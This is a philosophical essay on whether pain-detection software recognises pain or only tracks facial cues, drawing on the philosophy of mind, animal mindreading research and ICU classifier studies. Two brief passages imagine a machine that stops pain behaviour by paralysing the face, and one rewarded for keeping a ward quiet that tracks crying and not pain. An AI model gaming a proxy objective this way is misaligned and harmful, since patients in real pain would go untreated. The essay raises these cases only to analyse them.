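# Can a machine recognise pain in others, or only track pain behaviour?

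## What is the difference between recognising pain and tracking pain behaviour?

Pain recognition is the capacity to tell that someone else is in pain. People do this all the time from a face, a cry or a complaint, and engineers now build software that makes similar classifications from video. It is open to dispute whether such software represents the person as being in pain or only tracks the outward signs that usually accompany pain. The dispute draws on older philosophical debates about what makes a mental state concern one thing rather than another, how anyone knows other minds, and whether understanding pain requires having felt it.

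A patient is in intensive care after an operation. A camera on a trolley films the patient's face for sixty seconds from about a metre above the nose. Software turns the video into numbers for particular facial movements, such as a lowered brow or tightened eyelids. A classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into categories, uses these numbers to return either "no pain" or "severe pain". This time it returns "severe pain", and an alert goes to the nurse. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients*, built the camera and classifier and tested them on recordings of 61 patients in Beijing, but the alert is still only a proposal.

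A classifier that labels a patient's face as showing pain may or may not have recognised that the patient is in pain. A nurse who reached the same verdict from the same face would believe that the patient is hurting. The classifier also has an internal state, which tends to occur when the camera shows a face with a lowered brow and tight eyelids. That state might be something like the nurse's belief, or it might be only the last step in a process that sorts faces.

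### The terms

"Pain" here means the unpleasant experience itself. The International Association for the Study of Pain's revised 2020 definition calls pain an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pain describes two conflicting threads in the common-sense idea, since people speak of a pain both as a thing in the knee and as an experience that somebody has. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object that the official definition prescribes a connection with tissue damage and then allows exceptions, so that a patient can truly report pain while an observer looks for the damage and finds none. Their objection concerns the connection between pain and the body, and it doesn't affect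 the part of the definition that matters for recognition, which is that pain is an experience.

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. It can happen without pain, and IASP warns against inferring pain from activity in sensory neurons alone. Pain behaviour consists of observable signs that people usually link with pain, such as grimacing, guarding a limb, crying out or saying that it hurts.

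Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, describes two observers watching Jill fill a glass at the tap. Jill is in running clothes, red in the face and out of breath. One observer concludes that Jill is thirsty and so predicts that she will drink. The other makes the same prediction directly from the clothes, the breathing and the glass, without considering thirst. Borg calls the second method "smart behaviour-reading". It is smart because a behaviour-reader can generalise across situations, draw inferences and learn complicated associations, all without attributing a mental state to the person observed.

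Tracking pain means responding reliably to pain behaviour or other cues, whatever the response is about. Recognising pain means representing the other as being in pain, and not only as showing certain signs. A machine that only tracks pain could therefore still be far better than any nurse at predicting who will ask for morphine.

Philosophers use two terms to describe what representing something involves. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about rain. Content is what the state is about, together with what would make it correct or incorrect. The belief that it is raining is false if no rain is falling, even if a sprinkler has soaked the window. The word "pain" on a hospital monitor is about pain because the staff use it that way, but their use doesn't settle what the state inside the classifier is about, if anything.

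A naturalistic account of content is meant to distinguish recognising pain from tracking pain behaviour using only facts such as causes, correlations, functions and learning history, without assuming meaning or understanding at the start. Elliott's *Of Mice and Madmen* describes the same hope for mental states in general, that their relations to each other and to the world can be explained in terms such as causation and statistical normality. The objection is that an account limited to such facts cannot determine whether a machine recognises pain or tracks its signs.

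### Four cases in which pain and its signs come apart

The distinction between pain and pain behaviour matters because each can occur without the other. An actor playing a wounded soldier, for example, grimaces, groans and clutches a leg that does not hurt.

Conversely, a paralysed patient can be in pain without showing it. Elliott imagines George, a total paralytic, whose pain has the usual sort of cause, such as bodily damage, but none of the usual effects on behaviour. A similar problem arises in hospitals, where drugs that block the muscles can stop a face from moving without relieving any pain. Cui and colleagues excluded patients receiving such drugs from their study.

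A stoic could react to pain but chooses not to. In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) imagined an extreme version of this case, a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves to suppress every wince, scream and clenched fist. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, and they will admit to it in a calm, pleasant voice. Putnam then added a stricter community whose members deny having pains and pretend not to know the word.

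Putnam argued against logical behaviourism, the doctrine that talk about pain is really talk about actual and possible behaviour, by comparing pain to a disease. When doctors found the virus that causes polio, they said that some patients with every symptom had turned out not to have polio. They could also have found polio in someone with none of the textbook symptoms, because "polio" refers to whatever normally causes the symptoms rather than to the symptoms themselves. Putnam thought "pain" works in a similar way, as a name for what normally causes wincing and crying out. On this account, the actor shows pain behaviour without being in pain, while the super-spartan is in pain but doesn't show it.

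The fourth case comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1980 essay "Mad Pain and Martian Pain". It describes a man with "mad pain", which feels just like other people's pain but has unusual causes and effects. The pain turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no desire to prevent or stop it. Lewis compared him with a Martian who behaves as humans do when hurt but has no neurons. The Martian's mind is hydraulic, and his pain consists in the inflation of cavities in his feet.

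Lewis thought that the madman and the Martian were both possible and that a theory of pain had to allow for both. Each of the two leading theories allows for only one. Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* that under functionalism, to be in pain is to be in a state with the typical causes and effects of pain, which rules out the madman. Under the identity theory, pain is a particular physical state, such as the firing of certain nerve fibres, which rules out the Martian. Lewis allowed for both by defining pain relative to a population. A creature is in pain if it is in the physical state that plays the role of pain in creatures of its kind. The madman is in the state that makes other humans wince, so he is in pain even though he snaps his fingers. The Martian is in pain because its inflated cavities play the same role in Martians that the neural state plays in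 humans.

On Lewis's account, the madman's state is pain partly because of what that state does in other people, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to detect pain by watching an individual. Elliott argues that if "typical" just means statistically common, the account also does far too little to determine which state is pain. Suppose we define a rival state that matches the ordinary pain state in everybody except George, and in George is the state he is in when content. One man makes almost no difference to the statistics of billions, so the rival fits the typical role of pain as well as the original does, and by that standard contented George is in pain. Elliott sees this as a reason to repair the theory rather than drop it, but the example suggests that the fact a pain recogniser is supposed to get right may be hard to specify in naturalistic terms.

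### Accuracy, content and experience

People who ask whether a machine can "really" recognise pain may be asking about accuracy (whether it tells real pain from faked pain), content (whether its internal state is about pain or about signs of pain), or experience (whether it grasps what pain is like). Borg similarly distinguishes, in humans, between knowing that others have minds, knowing what their experiences are like, and being able to predict what they will do.

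Accuracy is the one criterion that engineers can measure, at least in part. Cui and colleagues measured it as agreement with hospital staff, who had scored each patient's face, body movements, muscle tension and voice. Their best classifier agreed with the staff about 85 per cent of the time when choosing between no pain and severe pain. The study did not set out to test for faking.

The content of a system's state depends on what would count as a mistake. When the actor grimaces in front of the camera, the system returns "severe pain". If its state represents the person as being in pain, the state is false. If it represents the face as showing a certain pattern of movement, the state is true, and whoever chose the words on the screen made the mistake. The paralysed patient, the super-spartan and the madman would presumably all get "no pain", which is false on the first reading and true on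 the second. The same machine with the same outputs is therefore either a poor recogniser of pain or a good tracker of faces. Scoring the outputs can't settle which it is, because we need to know the content before we can tell which outputs are mistakes.

Better performance does not settle whether a classifier recognises pain or only tracks signs of it. If real grimaces differed from faked ones in the timing of the eyelids, a classifier could learn the difference and never be fooled by an actor again. Its state could still be about either pain or eyelid timing. Putnam pointed out that the brains of super-spartans might reveal pain that their behaviour hides. But if the classifier also used brain scans, its state could be about the pattern in the scan rather than about pain.

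Animal researchers have struggled with a version of this problem for years. In an experiment that Borg describes, a low-ranking chimpanzee watched someone hide food, and later went for that food more readily if a dominant rival had not seen it being hidden. The chimpanzee seemed to be reasoning about what the rival had seen. Daniel Povinelli and colleagues replied that it could have relied only on an observable fact, whether there was a clear line from the rival's open eyes to the food. Any evidence for a mental state has to come from behaviour and circumstances, so an explanation that mentions only those always seems to be available, and Povinelli's side prefers it because it is simpler.

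Borg resists extending this to people, arguing that they can read behaviour successfully only against a background of attributing mental states. If something similar held for machines, very high accuracy across very varied cases would be some evidence that they recognise pain. But Borg argues only for the human case, and such evidence would still not be an account of what recognition is.

Poor accuracy also does not settle whether a judgement is about pain or pain behaviour. *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, a 2026 study set in a post-anaesthesia care unit, notes that health professionals may systematically underestimate their patients' pain. Those underestimates would still be judgements about pain, not just about pain behaviour.

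Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, considers what experience provides by asking what someone who has never tasted Vegemite lacks. According to Frank Jackson's "knowledge argument", the person lacks a special kind of information that no lesson in physics or physiology could supply. Lewis answers that the person instead lacks the abilities to recognise the taste when it comes again, to imagine it, and to predict their own reactions by imagining it. He compares this to a device with two faculties, one that stores and reasons with information and one that makes a template of any pattern it meets and applies the template to later patterns. Such a device could hold a complete description of a pattern it had never met and still have no template for it.

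A pain classifier's templates are of faces. Sorting faces perfectly would not give it the abilities that come with having been in pain, according to Lewis, or the information that comes with it, according to Jackson. Lewis's device also suggests that something might have a state about pain without knowing how pain feels, though some philosophers hold that understanding pain requires having felt it.

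### What depends on the answer

Self-report is the best measure of pain that clinicians have, but the patients for whom developers most want these systems cannot give it. *Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026) describes face-reading software being developed at the University of Virginia for infants, people with dementia and intubated patients. IASP states in its notes that being unable to communicate does not rule out being in pain. These patients often cannot give a later report to check the machine against, so it matters a great deal how staff interpret an output of "no pain". A nurse who knows that a patient has had a muscle-blocking drug will discount the still face, because the nurse is trying to judge the patient's pain and uses the face only as evidence of it. A machine that only reproduces a score for faces does not use the face as evidence of anything further. If staff accept its "no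 pain" output as a judgement about the patient's pain, a patient in agony may go without relief.

The answer also bears on whether a machine could act out of concern for someone's pain, rather than merely in ways that happen to help. To be concerned for someone's pain, the machine would need states that are about the pain. A machine that controls a patient's drugs might have the goal of stopping pain behaviour. A painkiller would achieve that, but so would a drug that paralyses the face. If the machine's states are only about signs of pain, it has no reason of its own to prefer the painkiller.

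## Why might a naturalistic account be unable to draw the distinction?

If a naturalistic account is right, some fact about causes, correlations, functions or learning makes a detector's state about pain rather than about faces. The simplest candidate is covariation, the tendency of two things to be present together and absent together. On this view, a certain kind of thought is about dogs because it occurs when dogs are around and seldom otherwise. Applied to a pain detector, the idea leads to a short argument:

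1. An internal state is about whatever it covaries with most reliably.
2. A pain detector responds to pain only by way of cues, such as a lowered brow.
3. A state that responds to pain only by way of cues covaries more reliably with those cues than with pain.
4. Therefore the detector's state is about the cues and not about pain.

Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, trace the difficulty behind this reasoning at least as far back as books by David Armstrong (1968) and Fred Dretske (1981) on how minds represent the world. The reasoning was not devised for pain detectors.

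Suppose a ward has 100 patients, 40 of them in pain. Of those 40, 36 grimace. Six of the other 60 grimace too, perhaps because they have just swallowed something bitter.

| | Grimacing | Not grimacing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pain | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Not in pain | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

A detector that fires on every grimace and nothing else will fire in 42 of the 100 cases. Its state matches grimacing in all 100 but matches pain in only 90 (the 36 people who hurt and grimace, and the 54 who do neither). Premise 1 therefore implies that the state is about grimacing. The ten cases where the state doesn't match pain are then not mistakes, because the detector was correct about grimacing in all 100.

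Other measures of covariation give the same result. When the detector fires, a grimace is certain and pain is about 86 per cent likely (36 out of 42). Firing raises the probability of a grimace by 58 points, from 42 to 100 per cent, and the probability of pain by about 46 points, from 40 to 86 per cent. A better detector would narrow the gap, but as long as it works through cues, it can't match pain better than the whole set of cues it responds to. If pain occurred exactly when the cues did, the detector would covary equally with both, and covariation could not determine which one it tracks.

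### How far the argument reaches

Roche and Sober examined eight theories on which content depends only on causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. On one theory, for example, a state is about whatever is certain to be present when the state occurs. They set two tests. A theory had to allow a state to be about something further back than its nearest cause, as a belief can be about a dog rather than the image on the retina. It also had to allow for error, so that someone who mistakes a distant fox for a dog has a false belief about a dog rather than a true belief about "a dog or a distant fox". None of the theories passed both tests.

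One of the eight theories can make a state about something other than its cues, and it looks well suited to pain. It holds that a state is about whatever is most probable given that the state has occurred. Imagine a detector that fires at a grimace, a cry or a guarded limb. In 100 firings, the patient is in pain 85 times, grimacing 60 times, crying out 40 times and guarding a limb 30 times. Pain is more probable than any single cue, so the state seems to be about pain. But "a grimace, a cry or a guarded limb" is present all 100 times, and Roche and Sober warn that such a combination may be more probable than the distal cause, here pain, even when no single cue is. The theory also fails their test for error, since "pain or a pretence of pain" is more probable than pain alone.

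They found one further theory that passes both tests, using an odd-looking measure that squares the probabilities, but it fails a stricter version of the test for error. They also don't assume that content must depend on probabilities alone. A naturalistic account may also appeal to functions and learning history, which premise 1 leaves out. So the argument, as it stands, threatens accounts based on covariation, not naturalistic accounts in general.

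A covariation account can't separate pain from pain behaviour by counting only what happens in normal conditions, such as on a ward with no actors, stoics or muscle-blocking drugs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains why. Even in good light and at the right distance, a dog causes a thought by way of an image on the retina, so the image is as good a candidate as the dog for what the thought is about. Likewise, if everyone in pain on the ward grimaced and nobody else did, the grimace would be as good a candidate as the pain for what a machine's state represents.

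If premise 1 is true, the software's state isn't even about grimaces. The software receives a grid of brightness values from the camera, and its state covaries more closely with those values than with any grimace. A nurse hears a groan through a vibrating eardrum, so by the same reasoning the nurse's belief would be about the eardrum.

### The "logical problem" in animal psychology

Psychologists met the same difficulty when they looked for evidence that animals attribute mental states to others. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability, which they called a "theory of mind". According to a review of *Mindreading Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosophers Gilbert Harman, Daniel Dennett and Jonathan Bennett each saw a problem with inferring the ability from the behaviour of an animal that cannot speak.

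Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, used this to criticise a whole programme of research. They accept that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour. A chimpanzee can, for instance, class pursed lips and bristling hair as a threat display and expect a charge. But an animal that inferred anger from the display would first need the category "threat display", and that category is enough to predict the charge. They ask what "unique causal work" is left for the idea of anger to do.

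Povinelli and Vonk argue that better controls do not help, because "control will chase control with no end in sight." In one version of the food-hiding experiments, one dominant chimpanzee watched the food go into a cup, and a different dominant then competed with a subordinate for it. A subordinate that was bolder with the newcomer might seem to know that the newcomer had not seen the food. Povinelli and Vonk reply that it need only have registered which animal was present and facing the food at the time.

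Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess ... a "theory of mind"*, added that researchers do not even agree on what it would mean for an animal without language to understand the concept of a mental state. Susan Hurley and Matthew Nudds had called the difficulty the "logical problem" in 2006. Halina (2015) explains it in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*. A mind-reader knows that a certain situation leads to a mental state and that the mental state leads to some behaviour. Anyone who knows both also knows that the situation leads to the behaviour, and can make the same prediction from the situation alone.

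The philosopher Robert Lurz gave a three-step recipe for removing the middle link, which Buckner (2014), in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, sets out in full. Here it is applied to a machine that predicts which patients will ask for morphine:

1. State the mind-reading explanation. The machine expects the patient to ask for morphine because it represents the patient as being in pain, and people in pain tend to ask for morphine.
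2. Find the observable grounds on which the machine would attribute pain, such as a lowered brow, tight eyelids and a guarded abdomen.
3. Put those grounds in place of the pain. The machine expects the patient to ask for morphine because the brow is low, the eyelids are tight and the patient is guarding the abdomen, and patients like that tend to ask for morphine.

Both explanations predict the same outputs. The same redescription also works for a nurse who discounts a patient's still face after reading that the patient has had a muscle-blocking drug. If we add the drug chart entry to the list of grounds, the nurse too can be described as following a complicated rule about faces and charts.

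Povinelli and Vonk did propose a solution, a test that makes the animal draw on its own experience. A chimpanzee first puts on a red bucket that blocks its sight and a blue one that it can see through. It then sees people wearing such buckets for the first time. If it begs only from the person in the blue bucket, it seems to have inferred from its own experience that this person can see. The philosopher Michael Roche argues in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection* that an observer could instead use its own experience as further evidence for predicting behaviour, without attributing a state to anyone else. Someone who remembers burning a hand on a stove might use that memory to predict that another person who touches a hot stove will shout, without considering what that person feels. A machine that had never been in pain could not even take an equivalent test, because it would have no experience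 of pain to draw on.

### The Fake Bananas experiment

Lurz thought a cleverer experimental design could defeat his own recipe. In his "Fake Bananas" design, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee live in rooms on opposite sides of a middle chamber, where they compete for food.

Both animals first get used to real yellow bananas and fake orange ones, which from a distance differ only in colour. The subordinate should learn that the dominant takes any yellow banana it can see and reach, and leaves the orange ones alone. Next, only the subordinate learns that a clear barrier leaves colours as they are, while a transparent red one makes yellow things look orange. The experimenters teach this with toys and similar objects, never bananas.

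In the test, the dominant sees a yellow banana through the red barrier and an orange banana through the clear one. The subordinate gets a short head start. Lurz argues that if it goes for the yellow banana, it has understood that this banana looks orange to the dominant, who will therefore ignore it. The line-of-gaze explanation now makes a different prediction, that the subordinate will stay away from the yellow banana, because both barriers let the dominant's gaze through and dominants take yellow bananas that are in their line of gaze.

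Buckner objects that Lurz did not fully follow his own recipe. To judge how a banana looks to the dominant, a mind-reader would have to consider the colours of the barrier and the thing behind it, as well as where the dominant's eyes are pointing. A behaviour-reader can use the same information. It could learn to treat "a yellow thing behind a red barrier" and "an orange thing in plain view" as equivalent, in the sense that other animals act the same way in both situations. It has watched the dominant ignore orange bananas in plain view, so it expects the dominant to ignore the yellow banana behind the red barrier, and takes it. The behaviour-reader therefore does exactly what Lurz predicted a mind-reader would do, without considering how anything looks to the dominant.

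The subordinate would still have to learn that the two situations are equivalent. It might notice that it first treated a yellow toy behind the red barrier just as it would treat an orange one. Experimenters could perhaps prevent this by letting it watch the objects without touching them. Buckner thinks no control could remove another source of evidence. Things appear to offer opportunities for action, which philosophers call affordances. When a barrier changes how a toy looks, it also changes what the toy seems to offer, and the chimpanzee can't experience one change without the other.

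Buckner noted in 2014 that most experiments of this kind had yet to be carried out. But if he is right, even a perfect result would not solve the logical problem. Nor would a pain detector that learned to treat a grimace in one patient and a racing pulse in another, drugged patient as equivalent. Penn and Povinelli had allowed that an animal is a genuine mind-reader if it groups outwardly different behaviours by the mental state behind them. Whether an animal that passed the test would meet that standard depends on what it takes to represent a mental state, which Buckner complains neither side has explained.

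### Borg's case against behaviour-reading

A behaviour-reading explanation may always be available without being a good one. Borg argues that, for people at least, it fails at Lurz's second step, because we cannot list the observable grounds without mentioning minds. Suppose someone who has not eaten for hours leaves a meal untouched. This might be evidence against the rule that hungry people eat what is in front of them, or for a different rule about people who dislike the food. To learn anything from the case, an observer has to consider whether the person likes the food. The same difficulty arises with a patient who grimaces all night and never asks for morphine, who may be comfortable enough or afraid of addiction.

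Borg adds that people predict behaviour from character, even in situations they have never observed. Girls in mixed maths classes put their hands up less often than boys, but someone who knows that Jill is good at maths and cares about the representation of women in science will expect her to put her hand up, without ever having seen her in class. Speech is also a problem for behaviour-reading. A person who says "Can we stop? I'm hungry" outside a bakery wants to buy something there, but the listener has to work this out because the speaker hasn't said so. A listener similarly has to work out what a patient means by "It's nothing".

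Borg also doubts that behaviour-reading is the simpler explanation, because a behaviour-reader needs a separate rule for every cue and setting, whereas a mind-reader can use a few general rules about what people want and believe.

These arguments make it unlikely that nurses are only very good readers of faces, but they are weaker when applied to machines. A machine can learn from far more examples than any nurse could see, and might rely on many narrow rules that no person could remember. With a trained classifier, people have already decided which recordings count as pain, so the sorting by mental state that Borg says is indispensable may have happened in those people rather than in the classifier.

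### Cows and the problem of distal content

Halina thinks the logical problem is far too general to count against animals in particular. The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out in 1958 that if a scientific theory uses unobservable things to connect observations, we can always drop the unobservable things and connect the observations directly. Scientists do not give up their theories for that reason. Mind-readers are not telepathic, so they too must work from something observable, and a sceptic can always describe their success solely in terms of what they observe.

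Halina proposes looking at many experiments together. Chimpanzees treat a competitor as unable to see food when it faces away, when its eyes are closed and when something opaque is in the way. If the competitor's inability to see is all that these situations have in common, the chimpanzees' similar responses are evidence that they are responding to it. The method should work for pain in principle, but it is harder to apply. Patients who grimace, cry out and guard a limb may all be in pain, but they may also all be injured, frightened or seeking attention, and an experimenter would have to separate pain from each of these.

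Buckner identifies the logical problem as a special case of the problem of distal content, which is to explain how a state can be about a distant thing when it covaries better with the nearby evidence for that thing. In his example, we recognise cows by their look, their mooing and the smell of manure. If someone disguised a horse of the right shape as a cow, played a recording of a cow and added the smell, we would all be fooled. Our concept of a cow therefore covaries better with that combination of look, sound and smell than with cows. A "cow-sceptic" could say that we have never thought about cows, only about cowish appearances.

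Buckner argues that the sceptic about chimpanzees has to explain why the cow-sceptic is wrong, and that this explanation may well answer the doubt about chimpanzees too. Without such an explanation, the argument isn't specific to chimpanzees, and amounts to doubting their knowledge because they can't prove that they are not brains in vats.

The same charge applies to the argument about pain detectors. Premises 2 and 3 are as true of cows as of pain, and people do think about cows, so premise 1 has to be false. But rejecting premise 1 does not show that any machine has states about pain, and the objector can still ask which other natural fact makes a state be about pain rather than about grimaces. Buckner has an answer, based on how a creature learns to use new evidence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no approach to separating the causes that matter for content from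 the rest is generally accepted. The approaches tried so far repeatedly risk assuming the meaning they are supposed to explain.

### Is pain a harder case than cows?

Someone who suspects that a cow is a costume can look for a zip or send a hair to a laboratory. If we suspect that a patient is acting, we can ask questions, scan the brain or see whether morphine helps, but these checks give us only more speech, physiology and behaviour, not contact with the patient's experience. We have also all seen plenty of real cows, but each of us has felt only our own pain, and Wittgenstein doubted that we could easily imagine another person's pain on the model of our own.

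The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a laboratory result is also a cue, and a determined enough hoaxer could fake it. We can also think about things we cannot check, such as how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died. The privacy of pain makes it hard to know whether someone is in pain, but it doesn't follow that nothing can represent them as being in pain.

The privacy of pain matters more if content depends on learning from mistakes. A farmer fooled by the costume can discover the error and look more carefully next time. On the ward of 100 patients, the detector makes ten errors about pain, and it can learn from them only if something reveals them. Patients who can talk may do so, but a machine corrected by what patients say might learn to track what they say rather than their pain. For infants and people with advanced dementia, the correction has to come from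 an observer who also relies on cues.

Buckner thinks that chimpanzees represent what others see, and not just where their eyes point, because line of gaze matters to a chimpanzee only as evidence of seeing. He does not make the same claim about weight. Chimpanzees choose stone tools that suit the nut and the distance they have to carry them, but they may represent only how hard a stone is to lift, since they would want to avoid effort anyway. A cry of pain seems closer to effort than to line of gaze, because it is loud and distressing, and people who hear it often want it to stop whatever the cause. A creature could therefore have reason to track crying even if it had no interest in pain, and so could a machine whose designers rewarded it for keeping a hospital ward quiet.

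## Is pain hidden behind behaviour in the first place?

The argument from covariation assumes that pain is separate from the grimace it causes and that only the sufferer can observe it. Several philosophers, many of them influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, reject this assumption. If they are right, someone who watches a patient wince doesn't infer the pain from a bare movement, and the objection to machines may rest on a mistaken view of what there is to recognise.

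It is natural to think that pain is hidden behind behaviour, because people know they are in pain without looking in a mirror and can often hide it from everyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, this view leads to the traditional problem of other minds, because if any behaviour might be a deception, everyone else might be an automaton. John Stuart Mill answered with an argument from analogy. Other people have bodies like his and show the outward signs that he knew feelings caused in his own case, so he concluded that they have feelings too. Critics objected that nobody could check this conclusion and that Mill was generalising from a single case. In section 293 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asked how anyone could "generalize the one case so irresponsibly".

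### Thinking of a pain one does not feel

Mill assumed he could at least conceive of someone else being in pain. In section 302 of the same book, Wittgenstein questions even that. If I have to imagine another person's pain on the model of my own, he writes, "this is none too easy a thing to do", because I must imagine a pain I don't feel on the model of one I do. I can easily go from imagining a pain in my hand to imagining one in my arm, since only the place changes. But if I imagine a pain in your arm that way, I have imagined feeling pain in your arm myself. I need the idea of a pain that hurts you and not me, and my own pains don't seem to supply it.

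Saying that your pain is the same thing I have often had doesn't explain what it is for you to be in pain. *Philosophical Investigations* compares this to explaining "It's 5 o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is 5 o'clock here. The explanation helps only someone who already knows what would count as the same time on the sun. Wittgenstein adds that we could equally say that a stove in pain has the same experience as a person in pain, but this wouldn't help us understand what it is for a stove to hurt.

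Norman Malcolm took section 302 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* to show that if I claim to learn what pain is purely from my own case, I risk "conceptual solipsism", in which I can't think about any mind but my own. This is worse than doubting whether other people feel pain, since even to doubt it I must understand what it would be for them to feel it. Colin McGinn traces the problem to introspection. If I learn what pain is by looking inward, my concept of pain includes a way of thinking about my experiences that only I have, and I can't easily remove that part to get a concept that applies to you. Thomas Nagel considered this conceptual problem more interesting than the question of how we know what others feel.

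Gareth Evans's "generality constraint" makes the difficulty more precise. I can think that Tom is angry only if I could also use my idea of Tom to think that he is tired, and my understanding of anger to think that Mary is angry. If I formed my concept of pain only by attending to my own, it seems I could not use it to think that Mary is in pain. P. F. Strawson argued that people could not ascribe experiences to themselves as they do unless they were prepared to ascribe them to others. He concluded that the idea of a person, a single thing with both a body and states of consciousness, is basic, and that we do not build it by adding a mind to a body.

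Gomes (2011), in *Is There a Problem of Other Minds?*, finds a weakness in Strawson's argument against thinking of pains as belonging to immaterial souls. Strawson objects that we couldn't identify the souls. Gomes replies that we can think about things we can't identify, such as well-camouflaged ninjas in his garden. To rule out souls, Strawson needs the further principle that a concept is meaningless unless experience can tell us when to apply it. Many philosophers now reject that principle.

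Gomes thinks the problem survives without that principle. If we experienced pain as wholly separate from the body, we would learn from feeling it only that there is pain, not that anyone has it. But people feel pain in a tooth or a foot, as something happening to a person with a body, and that kind of thing could also happen to another person.

A pain detector does not face the problem in this form, because its training starts with people's faces and not with its own pain. Gomes describes a solution that would suit such a machine. On this view, we understand pain through an unspoken theory, as whatever best explains why people wince, cry out and ask for morphine. The theory gives no special place to anyone's own pain, so nobody has to extend the idea of pain from their own case to others. Gomes worries that it also leaves out the painfulness of pain. Strawson's condition, as he worded it,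 doesn't exclude the machine either. It requires anyone who ascribes pain to themselves to be ready to ascribe it to others, but not the reverse.

Evans's constraint is harder to meet. Cui and colleagues' classifier can label any patient it films as being in "severe pain". But it has only two outputs, so it can't represent the same patient as frightened or bored. It also can't represent a patient in another room as being in pain. By Evans's standard, it does not have the thought that this patient is in pain. A system that could freely combine a larger stock of descriptions would come closer.

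### Criteria and symptoms

Wittgenstein treated behaviour as a criterion of pain rather than as something that hides it. He contrasted criteria with symptoms, which experience has taught us to associate with something else. His example in *The Blue Book* is angina (here a throat infection). Medicine defines the disease by a particular bacillus in the blood, so finding the bacillus is the criterion, while an inflamed throat is a symptom. Hertzberg points out in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices* that people who ask everyday questions such as "How do you know?" usually want a symptom, such as a nurse's answer that "Her pulse is racing."

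A falling barometer is a symptom of rain. Wittgenstein treats feeling wet and cold as a criterion of rain, even though the feeling can also mislead us, because when it does, the false appearance is by definition an appearance of rain. Similarly, an actor's grimace is a false appearance of pain, rather than of hunger or surprise, and nobody needed an experiment to discover that grimacing is connected with pain. Putnam's comparison with polio treats wincing as a symptom of an underlying state. If wincing is a criterion instead, part of what we mean by "pain" is that people in pain tend to behave this way.

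Wright (1984), in *Second Thoughts about Criteria*, lists five features that philosophers usually attribute to criteria:

- Seeing that the criteria for a claim are satisfied can give us knowledge that is proof against the sceptic.
- Criteria are necessarily good evidence for the claim and so help to fix its meaning.
- A claim usually has several criteria.
- Anyone can observe whether they are satisfied.
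- They are defeasible, which means that further information can always cancel the support they give.

Wright tried to make this notion precise in a 1978 lecture, but by 1984 he doubted that the last feature was compatible with the first two. He imagines Jones sitting miserably in a dentist's waiting room and claiming to have a badly infected molar. It seems reasonable to believe that Jones has toothache. But suppose that a great many people have lately been faking toothache to get out of compulsory games. Even with no particular reason to suspect Jones, and no better explanation of his behaviour, we might now hesitate to draw any firm conclusion. Jones's behaviour is therefore good evidence only so long as fakers are fairly rare, and we have to learn that they are rare from experience, not from the meaning of "toothache".

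Defenders of criteria have replied that pretence can't become too common, because the idea of pretending to be in pain depends on there being real cases to imitate. Wittgenstein similarly says that people sometimes disobey orders, but if nobody ever obeyed one, the concept of an order would lose its purpose. Wright calls this a false hope, because even a moderate number of fakers would be enough to make us stop relying on the behaviour.

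An engineer could program a machine to follow the defeasible rule. It would report pain when it detected a grimace, then withdraw the report if the chart showed that the patient had just swallowed something bitter. But Borg's smart behaviour-reader could follow that rule too. The convention that links grimacing with pain gives the English word "pain" its meaning, but a machine might produce reports that fit the convention without meaning anything by them.

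### Pretence and expression

Wright's difficulty assumes that the actor and the sufferer satisfy the same criterion for pain, which John McDowell denies. He holds that the actor only seems to satisfy it, and that later information can't overturn a criterion that really is satisfied. On his view, behaviour either expresses someone's pain or merely appears to, and we don't see the same neutral grimace in both cases and then interpret it. When the behaviour is genuine, "one can literally perceive" that the person is in pain. The observer experiences the expression of the pain, though not the pain itself, and that expression could not have been there without the pain.

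McDowell accepts that pretenders fool us. He argues that our capacity to perceive is fallible and sometimes gives us the real thing, sometimes a likeness of it. But this doesn't mean that we only ever see something common to both. *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge* questions whether his premises are consistent. McDowell grants the sceptic that genuine and illusory experiences can be indistinguishable, but to stop the sceptic from inferring anything damaging from this, he has to take a view that seems to conflict with it.

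If McDowell is right, then of the 42 patients who grimace in the ward of 100, 36 are expressing pain and six only look as if they are. A nurse who sees one of the 36 could see that the patient is in pain without inferring it from a movement. This would remove one version of the objection, because not every observer would have to infer pain from a neutral cue. But the detector fires for all 42, so the objector can now ask whether it sees expression or only movement.

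In *Seeing the anger in someone's face*, Stout argues that we can see anger in a face only if we understand its expression as a process rather than a static product. If the same is true of pain, single photographs are the wrong kind of input for a machine meant to recognise it. Video would be the right kind, but a machine can track how a face changes without treating the change as an expression of anything.

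Max Scheler worked in phenomenology, which studies experience as people live it. He said that we are directly acquainted with someone's joy in their laughter and with their pain in their tears. He gives the example of a crying child. One observer might see the child's face but no distress in it, another might see the distress and remain indifferent, and a third might see it and be moved. Scheler counts seeing the distress as empathy, even when the observer doesn't care, and calls the emotional response sympathy. On this view, a machine could recognise pain without being moved by it, but not if it saw only a face, as the first observer does.

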